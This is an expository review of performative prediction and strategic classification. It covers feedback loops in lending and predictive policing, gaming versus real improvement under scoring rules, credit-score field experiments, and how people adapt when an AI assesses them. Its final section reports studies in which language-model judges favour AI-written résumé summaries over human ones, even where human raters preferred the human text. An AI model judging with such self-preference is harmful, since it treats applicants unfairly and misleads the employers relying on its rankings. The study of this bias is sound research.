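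Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a scorer can always find such predictions efficiently. The result covers cases where predictions affect people's outcomes but not the facts recorded about them, and it holds even if people's response changes abruptly as the prediction changes. It also covers the drivers if the app can pick its predictions at random. If the app predicts a 49.9% chance of a jam on half of all days and 50% on the rest, the road jams on about half of all days. Anyone who treats the two predictions as practically the same will find them well calibrated.

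Perdomo proves that predictions can be perfectly calibrated, even within any group of people, and still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose, as an extreme case, that loan terms alone determine the default rate, and that it always matches the lender's prediction. Every prediction is then perfectly calibrated. But predicting 0% for everyone produces no defaults and no errors, while predicting 50% for everyone causes half of the borrowers to default and gives the lender no way to tell which half.

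Perdomo also shows that predictions that pass enough of these tests are stable in the sense of the 2020 theory. A scorer who keeps correcting a model until its predictions match the outcomes therefore moves toward a stable point, which may not be a good one.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

So far the lender has seen every borrower's outcome. Most scorers don't see every outcome, because their decisions determine which ones they can observe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

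Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. Its model overestimates the risk for freelancers (30% predicted, 10% actual) and underestimates it for shop owners (10% predicted, 30% actual). The lender approves the shop owners, sees many of them default and soon corrects the model. It refuses the freelancers, so it collects no evidence about whether they would have repaid, and the mistake can last as long as the lender keeps the same cut-off.

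Retraining therefore tends to correct errors in the applicant's favour but not errors against the applicant. The lender can't see the problem in its own statistics, because after the correction the model may be perfectly calibrated for everyone who gets a loan, and retraining will return the same model every time. Freelancers who would have repaid miss out on loans, and the lender loses their business without knowing it.

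Hiring has the same gap, because an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. Pymetrics, for example, used an employer's current staff as the standard for its model, so the standard excluded applicants the employer had turned down, however good they would have been at the job.

This problem is easy to confuse with the lender's rising default rate, since both involve a model and its past decisions. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish them by which part of the process the decision changes. They reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and found five types of loop, all of which can occur in lending.

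| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real qualities | A loan helps a business grow and become safer |
| Feature | The facts on record about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | What happens before the scorer records it | A high interest rate causes a default |
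| Machine-learning model | Which outcomes enter the training data | The lender never sees how refused applicants would have done |

The lender whose defaults rose to 12% was in an outcome loop. Its records were complete and correct, but its high interest rates caused more borrowers to default. The freelancers are in a machine-learning model loop. Their true default rate stays at 10%, but the records are misleading. A lender can be in both loops at once. Collecting the missing outcomes would correct the estimate for freelancers, but would not prevent defaults caused by high interest rates.

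Some feedback loops make a model fairer. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that at first underestimated one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error nearly vanished over time because the platform kept collecting accurate information about those users. In another simulation, users who got no recommendation left, and the newcomers who replaced them came more often from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. These are toy models, but they suggest it matters a lot whether people remain in the data after a bad score.

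### Police patrols and the crimes they find

The best-known example of missing outcomes comes from PredPol, a system that scored places. Police in Los Angeles and other American cities used it in the 2010s to predict from past incidents where crime would happen. It treated crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the objection that seismographs record earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas police record many crimes only where they patrol.

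Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained runaway feedback with an urn of red and black balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and the mix of colours represents the system's estimate of where crime is. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to A if it was red or B if it was black. If the officer finds a crime that day, the urn gains another ball of the same colour.

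Even if crime is equally common in both places, the share of red balls in the urn settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and early luck, rather than at the correct share of one half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. An officer who happens to visit A more often finds more crime there, and nothing in the records corrects for the extra visits.

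Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%. When A and B have equal numbers of balls, the chance of adding a ball on a given day is 5% for A and 5.5% for B, so B gets about 52% of the new balls, which would be the right share of patrols. But once B has 60% of the balls, the chances are 4% and 6.6%, so B gets 62% of the new ones. B's share of new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so in the long run the officer goes only to B.

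The long-run outcome can take a very long time to emerge. A's total grows roughly as B's total to the power 10/11. If each starts with one ball, A's balls could easily still make up a fifth of the urn after the officer has logged a million crimes in B. When the crime rates are this close, the randomness of the early draws is probably the more practical concern.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They compared the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. If patrols were proportional to estimated drug use, the neighbourhood with more recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of them. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent all patrols there.

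Real systems also use crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where the police are. Including these reports in the urn model brings the share of patrols much closer to the correct one. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, against the correct 56.7%. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which is doubtful. In simulations of PredPol itself, Ensign and colleagues found signs of runaway feedback even when the data included many reported crimes.

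The proposed remedy is to ignore some of the discovered crimes. If officers go to A on 90% of days, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. This cancels the effect of the extra visits, and in the simulations the urn then appeared to settle at the correct shares. PredPol's predictions also moved towards the correct shares, though they remained noisy. A statistician could get the same result by giving each crime less weight the more often police visit the place where it was found.

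The same correction could help a lender, but only if every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan. Weighting cannot recover information about the freelancers, because the lender's data includes none of them. To get that information, the lender would have to approve a few freelancers despite their scores.

The urn model is limited as evidence about policing because it shows what would happen if a system followed certain rules. Ensign and colleagues did not follow real patrols over time, and they assumed that patrols leave the amount of crime unchanged. Pagan and colleagues describe a different model, in which crime falls where police go and rises where they stay away. That would work against the runaway loop, since crime would eventually rise in the neglected neighbourhood and residents would have more to report. Recent accounts, such as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, still rely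 on the 2017 model, so it is better to treat the loop as a proven risk of a certain design than as a measured fact about any city.

### Learning from people who react

A scorer often tests a model on a sample of people before using it on everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study such tests when the people in the sample react to the predictions. They prove upper limits on how far a model's error on the whole population can exceed its error on the sample. These limits get looser as more people in the sample change. A job centre that uses a model to help more of its clients therefore learns less from them about future clients.

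In the worst case, a model's predictions come true in the sample but fail in the wider population. Suppose a bank tests a model in one town, where harsh terms cause the defaults that the model predicted. The bank then uses the model across the country, where borrowers with high risk scores go to a rival or get help from relatives instead of defaulting. The trial would have looked successful for reasons that do not apply elsewhere.

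Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had at least one change in their records 14 days later. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the population would exceed its error on the changed sample by no more than 0.3. That is a wide margin, since someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.69 on the loss they used. Nearly all of the margin, 0.29, came from the 3% of people whose records had changed.

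These are worst-case limits, so the real error may be far smaller. The study also had no records of real predictions, and in effect treated every change as a response to a model. Its practical advice still seems sensible. The first model, fitted before anyone had reacted, has the best guarantee for new people, and the later data are useful mainly for estimating how many people react.

### How far real people fit the theory

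The theory assumes that people respond to a model in a regular way, but there is little evidence that they do. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, surveyed the field and knew of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Collecting one would mean using many models on real people and observing how each affected them, which would be expensive and possibly unethical. Researchers mostly add an invented response to a real dataset instead. In their own test, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but assumed how borrowers would alter their figures and that doing so would not affect whether they repaid.

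People's real responses may not change smoothly as a model changes. The theory allows people to react to the exact numbers inside a model, but few applicants know those numbers, and most react to something simpler, such as a refusal or an interest rate. A cut-off can also turn a tiny change in a score into a large change in someone's life. The population as a whole may still change gradually if there are enough applicants on both sides of the cut-off, but it may jump if applicants fall into a few large groups. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that models of strategic behaviour start from assumptions about what each person wants instead of assuming smoothness.

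Strong convexity is a reasonable assumption for simple scoring formulas, but neural networks generally lack it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe newer versions of the theory that place the condition on a model's outputs rather than its parameters, which makes it easier for neural networks to meet.

People also take time to respond. Drivers may adjust to a new traffic app within hours, but borrowers may need years to learn what a lender rewards. Suppose that only half of the lender's borrowers respond to the latest terms in each round, and the default rate among the rest doesn't change. After the first 9%, the overall default rate then rises to 10.1%, 10.8% and 11.3%, instead of 11.25%, 11.8% and 12%. It still approaches 12%, but the slower rise looks even more like a worsening economy.

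Sometimes a scorer can work out its own effect. Between the first two rounds, the original lender raised its prediction by 9 points and saw defaults rise by 2.25 points. Dividing the rise in defaults by the rise in the prediction gives 0.25, and the lender could use this ratio to calculate that the default rate was heading for 12%. This works only if nothing else changed in between, and a mild recession could have produced the same figures. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting the risk of default separately for each interest rate, which would at least show the effect of harsher terms. But if a lender always gives the same terms to people with the same record, it cannot separate the effect of the terms from the effect of the record. To do that, it needs some similar borrowers on different terms at the same time.

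Even a complete distribution map would omit the case where nobody uses a model. According to *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), the original framework has the same gap because it compares models only with each other. The lender's 9% default rate in the first round resulted from a model that treated everyone as safe. Before that, a loan officer might have set the terms, and the default rate could have been 8% or 14%. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to seeking an equilibrium at all, arguing that institutions should keep supervising a model for as long as they use it. The mathematics gives that objection some support, since a lender that stopped checking once its predictions had settled would stop at 12%.

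## Gaming and real improvement when people know the rules

The theory of performative prediction mostly takes people's response to a model as given. Strategic classification, a slightly older branch of machine learning, derives that response from what people would gain by changing and how much money or effort the change would take. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two moves. First, the scorer publishes a rule for accepting people. Then each person, knowing the rule, changes the facts the scorer will look at if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort required. The scorer wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything.

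Suppose a school notices that children do better when their parents own many books, and starts using the number of books in admissions. Parents can then buy books that nobody reads to improve their children's chances, which is a simple case of Goodhart's law.

### A cut-off of 720 to find scores of 700

Suppose a loan is worth 100 to every applicant, and gaming costs 5 for each point it adds to a credit score. The lender wants borrowers whose true score is at least 700. Nobody will spend more than 100 on gaming, so nobody will add more than 20 points. If the lender sets the cut-off at 700, everyone with a true score from 680 to 699 will game their score up to 700 and get a loan.

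A lender who foresees this sets the cut-off at 720. Someone with a true score of 699 would now have to pay 105, and gives up. Everyone with 700 or more can still reach 720, so the lender again approves exactly the people it wanted. (Someone at exactly 700 pays 100 for a loan worth 100. If people who only break even stay put, as Hardt and colleagues assume, the right cut-off is 719.)

The lender's problem is solved, but qualified people between 700 and 719 now have to pay to pass. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the average cost qualified people must bear to be accepted the social burden of a rule. The table assumes one applicant at each whole-number score.

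| Cut-off | Unqualified people approved | Spent by unqualified people | Spent by qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 20 | 1,050 | 0 |
| 710 | 10 | 775 | 275 |
| 720 | 0 | 0 | 1,050 |

In this example, raising the cut-off shifts spending on gaming from unqualified people to qualified ones without reducing the total. Milli and colleagues prove that for a broad class of costs, a rule can be more accurate than one that ignores gaming only if it puts a higher burden on qualified people. They suggest the best cut-off will often lie between the one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one. A disaster relief agency, for instance, might tolerate some gaming to avoid making people in real need do more to qualify.

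The lender's solution also works only if everyone has the same costs. Suppose a second group of applicants has to pay 10 a point, perhaps because they have no relatives who can lend them money for a month. They can add at most 10 points, so a cut-off of 720 shuts out qualified members with scores from 700 to 709. Lowering the cut-off to 710 would let them in, but it would also let in unqualified members of the first group, and no other single cut-off would classify both groups correctly.

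Even when scores are equally hard for everyone to raise, one group can bear more of the burden. Milli and colleagues looked at 301,536 American FICO credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a higher cut-off left more of them further below it. The researchers used real scores but assumed how hard they were to raise.

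Even a scorer who knows what it would cost each person to change may be unable to compute the best rule. Hardt and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule if each state has its own price, as with books. For costs in general, even a reasonable approximation is too hard to compute. In tests on review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method did better than a standard classifier, even when people gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

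### When a rule leads people to improve

In the cases described so far, raising a borrower's score has not made the borrower any safer. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* when a rule can lead people to put their effort into something useful instead.

Their main example is a student with a test and some homework. In a simple version, an hour of studying adds 2 points each to the test and the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework. If the grade depends only on the test, an hour of cheating raises it by 3 points and an hour of studying by only 2. But if the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for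 between a third and two thirds of the grade.

This works because studying helps with both pieces of work, while a dishonest student has to fake each one separately. Matching an hour of study takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If cheating and copying were easier and each added 5 points an hour, the student could match it in 48 minutes, and no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that never penalizes better results can induce a given kind of effort, a weighted sum can too.

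A scorer who wants improvement should look for several signs that all rise with quality but are hard to fake together. A review site could rank restaurants by both ratings and visits, since better food raises both. But the scorer has to know how effort turns into results, which is difficult.

Some responses are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who worries about a child welfare risk score that counts a family's past use of public services. Parents might avoid food stamps to keep their score down, which would make their children worse off.

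### Why telling them apart is a causal problem

Suppose a software company notices that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects, and starts to favour applicants who contribute. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing teaches people to program, they become better engineers. But if good engineers just tend to enjoy contributing, the extra work raises applicants' scores without changing their skill. Contributions and skill would be correlated in both cases, so the company's old records could look the same.

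This example comes from Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They measure the improvement that a rule produces as

average quality after people respond to the rule − average quality without the rule.

A rule counts as encouraging improvement if the result is above zero, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Because the result is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if many people game it.

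The first term is the hard one because it depends on how people's quality would change if they changed particular facts about themselves. A model can predict quality very accurately from past records without containing that information. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that produce improvement is at least as hard as working out which facts cause which. Common sense is a poor substitute for working this out. For example, they cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive, even though it sounds plausible that it would.

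A score can encourage real improvement even when it uses features that don't cause the quality it measures, as long as the easiest way to raise the score involves changing something that does. A test result doesn't cause knowledge, for example, but a test can lead people to study if studying is the easiest way to do well. Rewarding a cause directly is usually the safest approach, but Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which rewarding only a symptom works, because changing the symptom together with its cause is easier than changing the symptom alone.

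Newer methods try to account for improvement when training a model. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) found that, on four of five datasets, a model trained to anticipate improvement produced more of it than one trained only to counter gaming. The method requires an estimate of how people's outcomes change when they respond, which is the same causal problem. If that is too hard to learn, the paper recommends using the model that assumes all change is gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) warns that a fairness rule equalising approval rates between groups can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if the firm applies it without considering how people will respond.

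### What borrowers did when they could see their scores

Credit is a good place to test these ideas, because researchers can check whether people with rising scores pay their bills. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports the largest experiment. In June 2015, the American student lender Sallie Mae began letting customers see their FICO scores on its website. Every quarter, it emailed about 90% of 406,994 borrowers, chosen at random, to tell them that a score was available. The rest could also see their scores but got no emails. The website showed each score with two short reasons for it, such as a limited credit history.

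After a year, 17.5% of borrowers who got no emails had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. The emails reduced this share by 0.7 percentage points and raised the average score by 0.7 points, from 676. These effects are small partly because most people ignored the emails, which increased the share who looked at their score by only about 8 percentage points. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, those who looked because of them became 9 percentage points less likely to pay late, and their scores rose by about 8 points. The effects mostly lasted through the second year.

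The assumption behind the larger figures is debatable, since an email from a lender might also remind people to pay. However, another group of borrowers stopped getting emails after three quarters, and a year later they were doing about as well as those who still got them, which makes a pure reminder effect less likely.

Most of this looks like improvement. Paying on time is very close to what lenders want to predict, so it is hard to call it gaming. The number of people with a credit card or similar account rose slightly, which could have been an attempt to raise their scores, but the rise was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The share of available credit that people used hardly changed.

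People also don't seem to have learned the rules. In a follow-up survey, borrowers who had been sent emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, but no better at identifying what would raise them. Only 3,511 people answered, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some borrowers paid more promptly because they discovered their credit was worse than they thought. Late payments fell most, by 3.2 percentage points, among people who started with scores between 600 and 638. People with lower scores benefited less, perhaps because their debts were already too far overdue.

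Knowing that a lender will report repayment can have a bigger effect. *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?* (Liao, Martin and colleagues, 2019) found in two field experiments that warning borrowers that their loan would go on a public credit register cut defaults by 3.7 to 7 percentage points. The effect was similar whether the warning came before people took the loan, when it could have scared off risky borrowers, or afterwards, when it could only change the behaviour of people who already had the money.

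### Buying a better score

Credit-builder loans are a more direct test of what happens when people set out to raise a score. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) studied one from a credit union in St Louis. The credit union puts $600 into a locked account. Each month for a year, the customer pays about $54 and can immediately get $50 back. The customer effectively borrows nothing and pays about $48 over the year for a repayment record that credit bureaus treat like that of an ordinary loan.

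The trial included 1,531 people who were interested in the loan. The credit union encouraged half of them to sign up on the spot and told the others to take a short online finance course first. Hardly anyone took the course, but the extra step discouraged people from signing up. The loan was taken by 30% of the first group and 12% of the second, which allowed Burke and colleagues to estimate the loan's effect by comparing the two groups.

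The offer had no detectable average effect on credit scores; the estimate was a fall of 1.9 points, well within the margin of error. But after six months, it had raised scores by about 15 points among the third of people with the least recent activity on instalment loans, such as car loans, and lowered them by about 17 points among the third with the most. Only about 18% of people took the loan because of the offer, so the effects on them must have been several times larger. At 18 months, the researchers found no clear difference in the offer's effect between these groups.

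The people whose scores fell had started to miss payments, mostly on their other loans. Their attempt to improve their scores had made their finances worse. Even a $54 payment, with $50 returned immediately, seems to have been too much for some of them, and 40% of all customers paid late on the credit-builder loan at least once.

The loans' effect on the scores' predictive power is less clear. They may have weakened it, because a year of payments into one's own savings is weak evidence of how someone would handle real debt. The researchers' account has changed over time. A 2019 summary of *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* reported that predictive power stayed intact, but the working paper by Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2019) has suggestive evidence that the loans weakened it in some cases. In the final version, the researchers write that the data don't allow firm conclusions. So the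 trial doesn't settle whether score-building products make credit scores less predictive.

The trial does show why sellers' success stories are unreliable. People who took the loan ended up with scores about 11 points higher than otherwise similar people who didn't. Since the offer had no effect on average, Burke and colleagues conclude that the product attracted people whose credit was already improving. A seller could easily mistake the difference for a benefit of the loan. Because signing up is itself a sign of improving credit, Burke and colleagues suggest that credit bureaus list these loans separately from ordinary ones. Evidence on other score-raising services is thinner, and they note that scams are common in credit repair.

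### Secrecy or disclosure

The case for secrecy is that people can't easily game a rule they don't know. CDEP's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a summary from a Columbia University research centre, says that disclosing a rule makes gaming worse. Law schools knew the U.S. News formula and found many ways to manipulate it. Hardt and colleagues accept that some scores may need to be secret to work well.

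But secret rules tend to leak, and people can often infer them by watching who gets accepted. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that secrecy then favours insiders. Applicants who can pay a former employee for advice will know what the model rewards, while equally good applicants won't.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) finds that hiding the rule can also make the scorer's decisions worse when people respond to an average of past rules because they can't see the current one. For example, this could happen to the lender described earlier. Its higher cut-off worked only because qualified people knew about it and raised their scores. If the lender moves the cut-off from 700 to 720 without telling anyone, qualified people between 700 and 719 see no reason to raise their scores, so the lender turns them all away.

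A scorer can also reveal a good deal safely. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that gaming is a danger only when people can easily change something by enough to affect the decision. Telling borrowers that late payments count against them carries little risk, because the main way to respond is to pay on time. Disclosure can also help people correct a model's mistakes about them.

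If a feature is easy to fake, the scorer can give it less weight instead of hiding it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this approach in a large field experiment in Kenya. They estimated how hard it was for people to change different behaviours and built those estimates into the decision rules. The resulting rules performed better than standard machine learning rules, and the method is meant to work even when everyone knows the rule. The scorer can lose useful information this way, since a feature that is easy to fake may have been a good predictor while nobody was faking it.

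The case for disclosure seems stronger for signals that people can change only by improving, and weaker for signals that are easy to fake and hard to replace, such as those a spam filter uses. The credit experiments support only part of this. Participants learned their scores, or learned that a lender would report their payments, but nobody published the exact formula. Fair Isaac discloses that payment history makes up 35% of a FICO score and the length of a person's credit history 15%, but keeps the detailed calculation secret.

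People can know a published formula and still not know which changes would really help them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who don't fully understand the rule, or how one fact about them affects another. They can waste effort on the wrong things even when they are honestly trying to improve. The credit-builder customers who fell behind on their other loans knew that a record of repayments would help their scores, but didn't know that they would struggle to keep up the payments. Job applicants judged by an AI often know even less than those customers did.

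## How people behave when an AI judges them

Many applicants who don't know how an AI model will score them assume that it rewards logic and facts and overlooks emotion and intuition. They may be wrong about the model. Several recent experiments measure how people behave when they act on such beliefs.

### The AI assessment effect

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In most of them, some participants learned that an AI would assess them and others that a person would, and the researchers compared how the two groups described themselves. Four studies used ratings from 1 to 7. In the table, a higher number means a more analytical approach. The third study's scale ran the other way, so its figures are reversed.

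| Participants | Number | AI judge | Human judge | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for an event-planning job | 278 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| People imagining a college application | 513 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| Representative sample of Americans imagining a job application | 1,166 | 5.46 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| People questioned twice, some days apart (first round) | 1,138 | 5.85 | 5.60 | 0.26 |

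The effect size is the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. With an effect size of 0.30, a random person from the AI group would look more analytical than one from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the judge made no difference. The effect is small, but it appeared in every study. The college applicants also rated themselves as less intuitive under an AI judge, at 4.20 against 4.82.

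The freelancers were applying for a real job, but Goergen and colleagues couldn't assign them to a judge strictly at random. A later study combined random assignment with a real prize, a place in a research pool. Its 1,789 participants ranked four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well each described them. The positions of the four analytical traits add up to 10 if they all come first and 26 if they all come last. The median total was 18 under a human judge and 16 under an algorithm, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical trait up two places.

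People also adjust their self-descriptions for human judges. In the study with two rounds, people who expected no assessment averaged 5.42. Expecting a human judge raised that average by 0.18 points, and expecting an AI raised it by 0.43. So if the unassessed answers are the honest ones, people described themselves less accurately for the AI than for the human judge.

Goergen and colleagues then asked how many people would get a different decision. If an employer accepted everyone who scored above 6, 27% of participants would pass only when an AI assessed them. Other thresholds gave a similar pattern. But few people answer a questionnaire identically twice, so some would cross any threshold by chance. And an employer with ten places would pick the ten highest scorers under either judge, so the shortlist would change only because some people adapt more than others. Younger people adapted more,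 for example, and the effect was no longer clear above the age of about 62.

### What weakened the effect

People seem to present themselves as more analytical to an AI because they believe it values analysis. Changing that belief changed their behaviour. In one study, participants wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, then ranked their traits much as people did for a human judge. In another, they wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human judge.

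Some employers tell applicants that an AI handles the early stages and a person makes the final decision. This arrangement roughly halved the effect, with a median rank sum of 18 for an AI alone, 19 for the combination and 20 for a human alone. In the representative sample, neither knowledge of AI nor familiarity with it made a detectable difference to how strongly people adapted.

People can adapt their behaviour to an AI assessor even when no AI is involved. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had just taken a hiring company's game-based assessment. Applicants who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was assessing them also reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the correlation was only 0.12. The company's software didn't use AI, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where co-author Klesse works.

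The experiments in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) support a more modest conclusion than De Bellis's bleak one that "We become what we believe AI wants to see". Participants changed how they described themselves for a few minutes, and those judged first by an AI and some days later by a human became less analytical again.

### Writing captions for ChatGPT

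People can easily describe themselves differently, so a test with real work is more informative. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) recruited 208 people in the United States in November 2024 to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. Each caption had to be 150 to 400 characters long, and the judge would look for interest, effort and accuracy. Participants earned $8, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, judged the captions of 105 participants, and a graduate student judged those of the other 103. The same share of captions won a bonus under either judge, so believing that ChatGPT was lenient gave participants no reason to try less hard.

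Whoever the official judge was, both ChatGPT and three graduate students later graded every caption.

| | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Students' grade (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

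People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote more in less time. Almog and colleagues also conclude that their work was worse, but in the students' grades this is true only after adjusting for length. An extra 100 characters raised the students' grade by about one point. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so their grade should have been about 0.22 points higher, but it was only 0.10 points higher. At equal length, they were therefore about 0.12 points worse. The paper's estimates of this gap range from 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on the grader.

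Whether the adjustment is fair depends on what the employer wants. The choice of judge made the captions longer. An employer who trusts human readers and doesn't mind length got slightly better captions from the ChatGPT group, but one paying for careful, concise work did worse. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the students, a large saving to set against any loss of quality.

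Pasted text was the main sign that someone had used an outside tool such as ChatGPT. The doubling depends on few people, as 26 participants pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions and accounted for roughly three quarters of all the pasted captions. People may also have been less embarrassed to use a tool when no person was judging them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), 450 remote workers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. They followed the recommendations less often when a human evaluator could see whether they did, and their performance suffered.

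### Trying less hard for a machine

Almog and colleagues asked participants how happy a high score from their judge made them, apart from the money. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.41 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT. People may try less hard to earn praise from a machine if they value it less.

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among volunteers in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, which asked 1,491 Americans to write fundraising messages for a non-profit that works on food insecurity. Those with little commitment to the cause put in 11% to 14% less effort when an AI would evaluate them, while strongly committed volunteers worked equally hard for an AI or a human. Paying for performance didn't help. An AI that explicitly applied human criteria didn't help either because, as Abel and colleagues see it, the main problem was a belief that AI is bad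 at recognising quality. That belief seems harder to shift than the belief that AI prefers analytical people.

Workers may also mind a machine's criticism less. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 people do production tasks in the video game Minecraft under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a muted emotional response, and worry that employers could use it to exploit people without the usual protests. If people care less about a machine's opinion, that could explain both this result and the volunteers' lower effort, but this is a guess because the tasks were so different.

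### Do language models prefer their own writing?

Another natural guess is that an AI will favour an application written by an AI, and there is decent evidence for this. Self-preference is a language model's tendency to favour its own text over equally good text from another source.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favor their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had several models each write a new one from the rest. They then gave a model only two summaries of the same person, its own and the original, and had it pick the stronger.

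Bias here is the model's chance of choosing its own summary minus its chance of choosing the human's. After adjustments for length, tone and other features of the text, it was between 67% and 82% for the five larger models. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it picks its own summary in 91% of pairs and the human's in 9%. Small models were less biased, and the smallest showed no significant preference for its own writing. Xu and colleagues also had people compare some of the pairs, and the three models in this test tended to choose their own summaries even where the raters preferred the human's.

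Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this could affect a shortlist. In each run, five résumés with human summaries and five with summaries by the judging model competed for four interviews. Applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. The size of this effect is unclear because elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" to mean a difference between two probabilities. If the 60% is a ratio, these applicants took about 2.5 of the four places, instead of the 2 expected with no advantage. If it is a difference, they took about 3.5.

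Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they took a majority vote among the model and two small models with little self-preference.

| Model | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

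The vote reduced bias more, but it lets two weak models outvote a strong one. Choosing candidates at random would also eliminate self-preference, so an employer would need to check that the vote still picks good candidates.

It's also doubtful how much of this bias comes from models preferring their own writing. When models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the preference was weaker and inconsistent, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. Much of the bias against human writing may be a general preference for AI prose. If so, using some AI would matter more for an applicant than using the same AI as the employer.

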